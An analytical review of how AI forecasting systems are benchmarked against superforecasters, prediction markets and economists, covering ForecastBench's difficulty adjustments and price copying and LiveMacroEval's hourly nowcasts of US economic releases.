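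Dataset questions have no market price, so the method estimates their difficulty from the entrants' scores. It assumes each score is the sum of a forecaster term, a question term and random error, and it estimates the forecaster and question terms together. Models that took part in more than one round allow comparisons between rounds.

Suppose the superforecasters averaged 0.12 in 2024 and an older model averaged 0.15 on the same questions. In a later round, the older model averages 0.19 and a new system averages 0.16. The older model's increase of 0.04 is the method's estimate of how much harder the later questions were. Subtracting it from the new system's score gives 0.12, the same as the superforecasters' average.

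But the older model may have done worse partly because its knowledge was out of date. If outdated knowledge explains half of its decline, the later questions were only 0.02 harder and the new system's score should be 0.14. Zhang and Stadie found this kind of decline in ForecastBench's archive, where models did worse relative to the crowd on questions further from their cutoffs. The comparison is therefore biased in favour of newer systems.

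The institute limits the bias by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. A comparison between July 2024 and summer 2026 therefore depends on a chain of models, and each link adds error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its ranking relative to them was entirely extrapolated.

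The market adjustment doesn't rely on such a chain, but it assumes that beating the market was equally hard in both periods. A lead over the market on questions that resolve quickly also may not carry over to questions that take longer. Cassi's system appears to have entered in the round of 10 May 2026, so every market question in its August score had resolved within about three months. The superforecasters answered 90 questions, and their score covers the 57 that resolved over two years.

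*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, tested whether a set with many uncertain questions could make the forecasters who answered it look better. Forecasters in general did better relative to the market when its price was close to 50%, but correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

The adjustment also changes published scores even when the forecasts stay the same. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty back before it calculates the Brier Index, and that average changes as new questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their lead over the market stayed at 0.0173. Comparing an index from April with one from August is therefore misleading.

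The change in ranking over those months was real, however. When the results are converted back to Brier scores, the best AI entry was about 0.002 worse than the market price in April, while Cassi's newer system was 0.022 better in August.

### Copying the market price

Systems on the main leaderboard receive the freeze value, so they see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

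Copying a price is not temporal leakage, because the price was public at the forecast origin and belongs to the information set. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them in their explanations. But a copied price is no evidence of a system's own ability, so Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by only copying prices. The table gives the results for 11 August 2026.

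| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi, May 2026 version | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown to entrants | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower, so they would have done at least as well by submitting the price they were given. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they typically scored 68.1, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

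These figures do not show how any particular system works, because a system may match the market closely by reading the price, fetching a newer one, or reaching the same conclusion independently. Some of the top 30 entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market on 41% to 67% of questions. But half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where good forecasters will often agree.

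Murphy built a rule that uses no language model. It copies the freeze value on market questions and gives the usual share of Yes answers for each type of dataset question. In the two rounds from autumn 2025, this rule scored 69.9 overall and the version of Cassi's system then in use scored 70.8, but the difference was not significant. The rule's score may have benefited slightly from hindsight, because Murphy says in one place that the shares come from earlier data and in another that they come from all ForecastBench questions. Murphy's own system scored 73.3 in a backtest, whereas Cassi submitted its forecasts live.

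### One leader among 527 entries

With hundreds of entries, some will lead by luck. Dominus compared each of 527 forecasters with the market price and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The test used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate than the one the entrants saw, so some of the 442 may have matched the price they saw. Dominus nevertheless describes the result as losing to the price the entrants "were handed".

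Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market by a statistically significant margin. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero, and about two of those would appear significantly better by chance alone.

Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two, because others had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024 for their earlier record. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the institute singled out its system in July for doing well on many of the same questions. A fairer test would score Cassi's present system only on rounds that began after the announcement.

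### Good Judgment's objection and the next human round

Besides the age of the human forecasts, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in humans' lead over AI, objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and did little updating. The claim that they worked largely alone is overstated. According to *ForecastBench*, participants moved to a group stage about halfway through the nine days, where they could read one another's reasoning and discuss each question. But each question drew only about eight forecasts on average, and Good Judgment says that even its most basic projects use at least 16 people per question.

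The company also argues that the dataset questions have become an open-book exam. The templates and sources are now public, so AI teams can tune their systems on two years of past rounds, while the superforecasters saw the questions once. This doesn't leak future information, and a system that has learned the base rates may be useful in practice, but its score on familiar templates will overstate its skill on new kinds of questions.

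Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on forecasting Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions as evidence that AI systems rely on markets. An AI system matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices, while superforecasters did better than both. The test provides little evidence about forecasting in general because it was a backtest and the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled rate decisions a year.

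A new round of human forecasts would be more informative than further adjustments to the old one. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced plans for a new round in autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. If people and current systems answer the same questions on the same day, they can be compared without relying on a chain of older models. Good Judgment expects little from a new round if the format stays the same, and would prefer a continuing contest in which forecasters can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the topics.

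The institute also plans quantile questions, which ask for a figure that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. Data revisions would affect these scores less, because a small revision would change the error slightly instead of changing the answer from Yes to No.

### Metaculus, FutureX and Prophet Arena

Metaculus runs tournaments for forecasting bots, with $175,000 a year in prizes. Like ForecastBench, they are live tests, but their horizons are shorter. Murphy describes 113 questions from the spring 2025 tournament, asked between 22 April and 15 June, including whether Harvard University would lose its tax-exempt status before July. All 113 had resolved by 1 July, so there was no long period in which questions could resolve only as Yes. The questions also came without a market price or crowd forecast to copy.

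Professional forecasters take part in each quarterly Metaculus competition, which keeps the human comparison up to date. Good Judgment reports that, according to Metaculus, these forecasters have beaten the AI systems every time "by a large margin". This appears to conflict with the parity result on ForecastBench. Part of the reason may be that the AI systems in the Metaculus competition are not given a market price, since ForecastBench's baseline models lose most of their skill on market questions without one. The two tests also use different people, questions and AI systems, so neither result refutes the other.

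FutureX adds live questions every day, and the Agentic Time Machine used its resolved questions for backtests. FutureX mainly scores whether answers are right or wrong, not the probabilities assigned to them, so a system gets the same credit for a correct answer whether it was barely confident or nearly certain. Some questions ask for an exact figure, such as a share's highest price on a given day. The source and version of the data matter more for these questions than for yes-or-no questions, because any revision to the figure can make a correct answer wrong.

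Prophet Arena groups related yes-or-no questions into a single market, such as one for each candidate in an election. If one candidate wins, the others lose, so questions about three candidates provide only one independent result. When Murphy wrote, Prophet Arena had not released its past data. Outside researchers would need that data to check its scores, as Dominus did for ForecastBench.

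## LiveMacroEval's hourly forecasts of economic releases

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters and market prices. AI forecasts of economic figures can also be compared with those that professional economists publish before each official release. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give AI agents the same task in LiveMacroEval, a live test described in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* The task, called *nowcasting*, is to estimate a figure for the current or just-finished period before the statistical agency publishes it. Central banks run nowcasting models because they have to judge the state of the economy before the official figures are available.

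### Sixteen indicators and an estimate every hour

The test covers sixteen US indicators in four groups.

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Supply and production | Real GDP, industrial production, durable goods orders, ISM manufacturing index |
| Demand and inflation | CPI, PCE price index, producer prices, real consumer spending, retail sales, ISM services index |
| Labour market | Payrolls, unemployment rate |
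| Housing | Building permits, housing starts, new home sales, existing home sales |

The two ISM indices come from monthly surveys of companies. For each indicator, the agents start forecasting in the last week of the month it covers and stop at the official release. For the March 2026 CPI, they forecast from the end of March to 10 April. Every hour, each agent chooses its own web searches and returns one number per indicator. The four agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, 235B and 80B. The main run covered figures for November 2025 to March 2026, which came out between 1 December and 5 May.

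Because the test is live, it avoids the main weakness of the retrospective inflation forecasts. Zhao and colleagues also let GPT-5 keep forecasting for five days after three releases. Its estimate of March inflation jumped from around 2.6% to the official 3.3%, while its estimate of unemployment moved from about 4.4% to 4.3% and its estimate of first-quarter GDP growth from between 2.1% and 2.3% to 2.0%. They infer from these changes that the errors before the releases came from uncertainty, not poor searching. This inference is less convincing, because a headline figure is much easier to find than the scattered evidence that precedes it.

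### The professional forecasts and their timing

The main benchmark is the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of up to about 80 economists, which covers all sixteen indicators. Five regional Federal Reserve banks each supply a nowcast of one indicator: Atlanta, New York and St. Louis for GDP, Cleveland for CPI and Chicago for unemployment. The last benchmark is an automatic ARIMA model, which forecasts each series from its own past values.

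These forecasts and the agents' estimates are made at different times. Economists can revise their Bloomberg entries until the announcement, while an agent's last estimate may be an hour old or more. The Federal Reserve figures can be days old, and the Chicago Fed updates its forecast only twice a month. The ARIMA model makes one forecast at the start of the window and never updates it, so an agent may beat it because the agent has had several more weeks of news.

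The professional forecasts are not independent of each other either, since the Chicago Fed uses the Bloomberg consensus as one of its inputs. In their charts of errors over time, Zhao and colleagues also use the first published consensus for earlier dates, before anyone had it. This gives the economists a small advantage from future information, but it does not affect the main score, which uses the final consensus.

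### A score based on share prices

The *LiveMacro Score* weights errors by how strongly each release has moved share prices in the past. Let x be the released figure, c the consensus and σ the typical size of the gap between them. The surprise is

S = (x − c) / σ.

Using releases from 2010 to October 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated how far a surprise of one unit moved S&P 500 futures between five minutes before the release and thirty minutes after it. They call this effect β. An agent's estimate x̂ then implies a share-price move of

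r̂ = β(x̂ − c) / σ,

while the consensus implies no move at all. If r is the actual move, the score is

(A − B) / (A + B), where A = Σr² and B = Σ(r − r̂)².

The consensus scores 0 by construction, and a perfect prediction of every share-price move scores 1.

For CPI, β is −0.112%. Suppose the consensus is 3.0%, σ is 0.1 point and an agent forecasts 3.1%, which implies that futures will fall by 0.112%. If futures fall by 0.2%, the agent scores 0.68. If they rise by 0.05%, it scores −0.83, even if inflation is exactly 3.1%.

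The score therefore measures something other than accuracy. *Missing Events in Event Studies* (Gürkaynak, Kisacikoğlu and Wright, 2020) found that markets also respond to news in a release beyond the headline number, which no forecast of that number can capture. Published figures from a second run in July and August 2026 imply that an agent that knew every release in advance could have scored at most about 0.57.

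The weights are also very uneven. CPI and the ISM manufacturing index together carry 61% of the total, while existing home sales carry 0.06%, so the score effectively depends on fewer than five indicators. Zhao and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that simple totals are worse. Existing home sales would account for 45% of a sum of squared errors, only because their units are large.

### Simulated bets

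The *LiveBetting Score* uses Polymarket contracts, each of which pays $1 if the released figure falls within a certain range. Every hour the simulation stakes $1 on the range that contains the agent's latest estimate. At a price p the stake buys 1/p contracts, so the return over N bets is

R = (1/N) × Σ(1/p for each winning bet) − 1.

An agent scores higher if it bets on the right range before the market price reflects it. If it makes ten $1 bets and four of them are on the right range at 20 cents, it gets back $20 for its $10, a return of 100%. If those four bets were made at 80 cents, it would get back only $5, a loss of 50%.

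### Results for the four agents

The table gives the LiveMacro Score under three ways of choosing the agent's estimate. The last column shows how often the agent correctly predicted the direction of the share-price move, weighted by the size of the move, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecaster | Last estimate | Average score, last five estimates | Median estimate, day before | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
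| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.010 | −0.017 | 0.572 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.055 | −0.007 | 0.388 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.101 | −0.132 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.124 | −0.168 | 0.567 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.119 | −0.118 | – |

GPT-5's tie with the consensus depends partly on which hour's forecast is scored. From 2 to 7 April, its estimates of March inflation had a median of 2.5%, and the middle half spanned 0.4 percentage points. Its last estimate before the release was 3.3%, which matched the official figure. In the betting simulation, where every hour counts, it lost $86.50 of the $128 it staked on that release.

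The next table breaks the results down by group. The first two columns show scores within each group for the two agents with full published figures. The last column sums the indicators' published contributions to the average agent's overall score of −0.044.

| Group | GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B | Average agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and production | +0.057 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Demand and inflation | −0.003 | −0.034 | −0.039 |
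| Labour market | about 0 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Housing | −0.021 | +0.060 | −0.001 |

Zhao and colleagues write that LLM agents "materially exceed" the consensus on supply and production and on housing. The best agent in each group did, but the average agent fell slightly short in both. Nearly all of the average agent's overall shortfall came from demand and inflation, especially CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index. Qwen3-80B was among the two weakest forecasters in three of the four groups. Claude's largest shortfall was on GDP. It predicted growth of 4.24% for the fourth quarter of 2025, against a consensus of 2.8% and a first release of 1.4% in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). Bloomberg's *US GDP Grows 1.4%, Missing Forecasts on Shutdown, Trade* (2026) reports that the released figure was below every forecast in its survey of economists.

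An appendix reports plain forecast errors, but only for February and March 2026. The consensus was almost exact on CPI, the PCE price index, consumer spending and retail sales, so no agent improved on it, and none clearly did on GDP or durable goods. All four agents beat the consensus near the release on payrolls, producer prices and the ISM services index, but only Claude and GPT-5 did on unemployment. On housing, the agents usually overtook the consensus in the last days before the release, with Claude the most consistent and GPT-5 and Qwen3 the weakest. Qwen3-235B's weak result here contrasts with its top LiveMacro Score for housing, but the two measures cover different months and reward different things.

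The agents made their worst shared errors when a series changed direction sharply. The table shows their last estimates before three such releases, as monthly percentage changes.

| | Durable goods, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official release | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
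| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

### Thousands of bets on five outcomes

The betting results cover only CPI, unemployment and GDP. On CPI, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 91.5% and the consensus 44.2%. Qwen3-80B made 11.2% and Qwen3-235B 1.0%, while GPT-5 lost 40.2% and Claude 72.0%. On unemployment, Claude did best. GPT-5 lost money but finished ahead of the Chicago Fed.

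The consensus and both Qwen agents lost every unemployment bet. The consensus forecast was always close to the official rate, while Qwen3-235B kept forecasting 3.9% when the rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. A bet loses the same amount whether the forecast misses narrowly or widely, so returns are a poor measure of accuracy.

On GDP, all four agents made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, but the New York Fed came first. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in its March window, but every GDP bet in the simulation depended on the same first-quarter figure. The comparison across all three indicators depends on only five official figures. Beating GDPNow once is also weak evidence of better forecasting, since the Atlanta Fed puts the average error of its final forecasts at 0.82 point, more than the width of a betting range.

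BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at 2.0%, on the border between two of the betting market's ranges. Struct's *Will US GDP growth in Q1 2026 be between 2.0 and 2.5* reproduces the market's rules, which count a borderline figure towards the higher range and ignore later revisions, so the range from 2.0% to 2.5% won. A first release a tenth of a point lower would have reversed the betting results. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) lowered growth to 1.6%, and bets on that range would have lost if revisions counted. In June BEA raised growth to 2.1%, which would have put it back in the winning range.

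### Did the agents copy the economists?

The prompt tells agents to gather "expert consensus", so Zhao and colleagues ran three tests for copying.

1. They measured the distance between each agent's last estimate and the public forecasts. The median distance from the Bloomberg consensus was 0.42σ, and it did not shrink steadily as the release approached.
2. They checked whether daily changes in the agents' estimates of CPI and GDP matched changes in the professional forecasts. The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.11.
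3. They looked at whether GPT-5's largest revisions came within a day of an update by the Cleveland, Atlanta or New York Fed. They did not cluster there.

The tests make outright copying unlikely but don't rule out heavy reliance on the consensus. An agent that started from the consensus every hour and added a random adjustment would pass all three tests, because its distance from the consensus would stay roughly constant and the random adjustments would obscure any movement the two shared.

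Zhao and colleagues also argue that agents couldn't have retrieved the consensus, because Bloomberg sells it only to subscribers. But for the July and August run, the researchers took the consensus from Investing.com's economic calendar, and GPT-5 cited Investing.com in its explanations. Such sites made up a small share of the citations, while official statistical sources made up 62%. Even if agents did read the consensus, that would not be leakage, just as reading a market price is not leakage on ForecastBench.

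GPT-5's explanations show independent work of uneven quality. Zhao and colleagues recomputed 652 of its calculations and found that 93.4% were correct, but this check did not cover the economic reasoning. In one example, GPT-5 started from a quarterly GDP level of $24,066 billion and applied a full year's growth of 1.3% to a single quarter, which gave $24,379 billion instead of about $24,144 billion. It then made what it called a modest reduction, to $24,050 billion, which was below the starting level and turned a forecast of growth into one of decline.

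### What "comparable to professionals" establishes

Zhao and colleagues describe the agents' overall accuracy as broadly comparable to the professionals'. Over five months of data, the best of the agents did about as well as the consensus on a measure that gives most weight to the releases investors care about. The comparison has some value because no agent could have known the answers. Alam and colleagues had found ChatGPT's real-time inflation forecasts inaccurate and stale, but these agents had web search and often picked up fresh news.

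But an agent that submitted the consensus as its own forecast would have scored 0, better than three of the four agents and 0.004 behind GPT-5. Tying with the consensus is therefore no evidence that an agent could forecast as well without the economists.

The published intervals also understate the uncertainty. The main ones vary the share-price weights but keep the same releases, so they don't show how much the score might differ in another half-year. Each monthly indicator had at most five releases, and GDP had two. For CPI, the consensus was within 0.1 point of the official figure in four months out of five. The exception was probably November 2025, when CME Group listed a consensus of 3.1% and the official figure was 2.7%. If so, that month accounts for at least 80% of the squared CPI surprises in the sample. That month's data were also flawed because a government shutdown had stopped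 price collection throughout October, according to Bloomberg's *‘Swiss Cheese’ CPI Report Raises Doubts About US Price Data* (2025).

The second run, from 9 July to 7 August 2026, gives some idea of how unstable the scores are. GPT-5 scored −0.118 and Claude −0.080. A team of Claude agents, in which one gathers evidence and another checks it, scored +0.020, but its lead over the single agent was not significant (95% interval −0.093 to +0.209).

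Caution explains part of the team's better score. Let k be the size of the share-price moves an agent predicts, relative to the actual moves, and let φ be the correlation between the two, calculated without subtracting their averages. Zhao and colleagues show that an agent beats the consensus only if

k < 2φ.

The single Claude agent had k = 0.34 and φ = −0.08, so it departed far from the consensus and gained nothing. The team had k = 0.10 and φ = 0.25, a correlation so weak that an agent does best by staying close to the economists' consensus.

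All four models date from 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may do better. The task is also easier in one respect than most forecasting, because the period in question is over or nearly over and much of the evidence is already public. Success at it is little evidence that a model can forecast inflation a year ahead. Researchers could run the agents with and without access to consensus forecasts, as ForecastBench does with market prices, to measure how much the agents add to what economists already publish.
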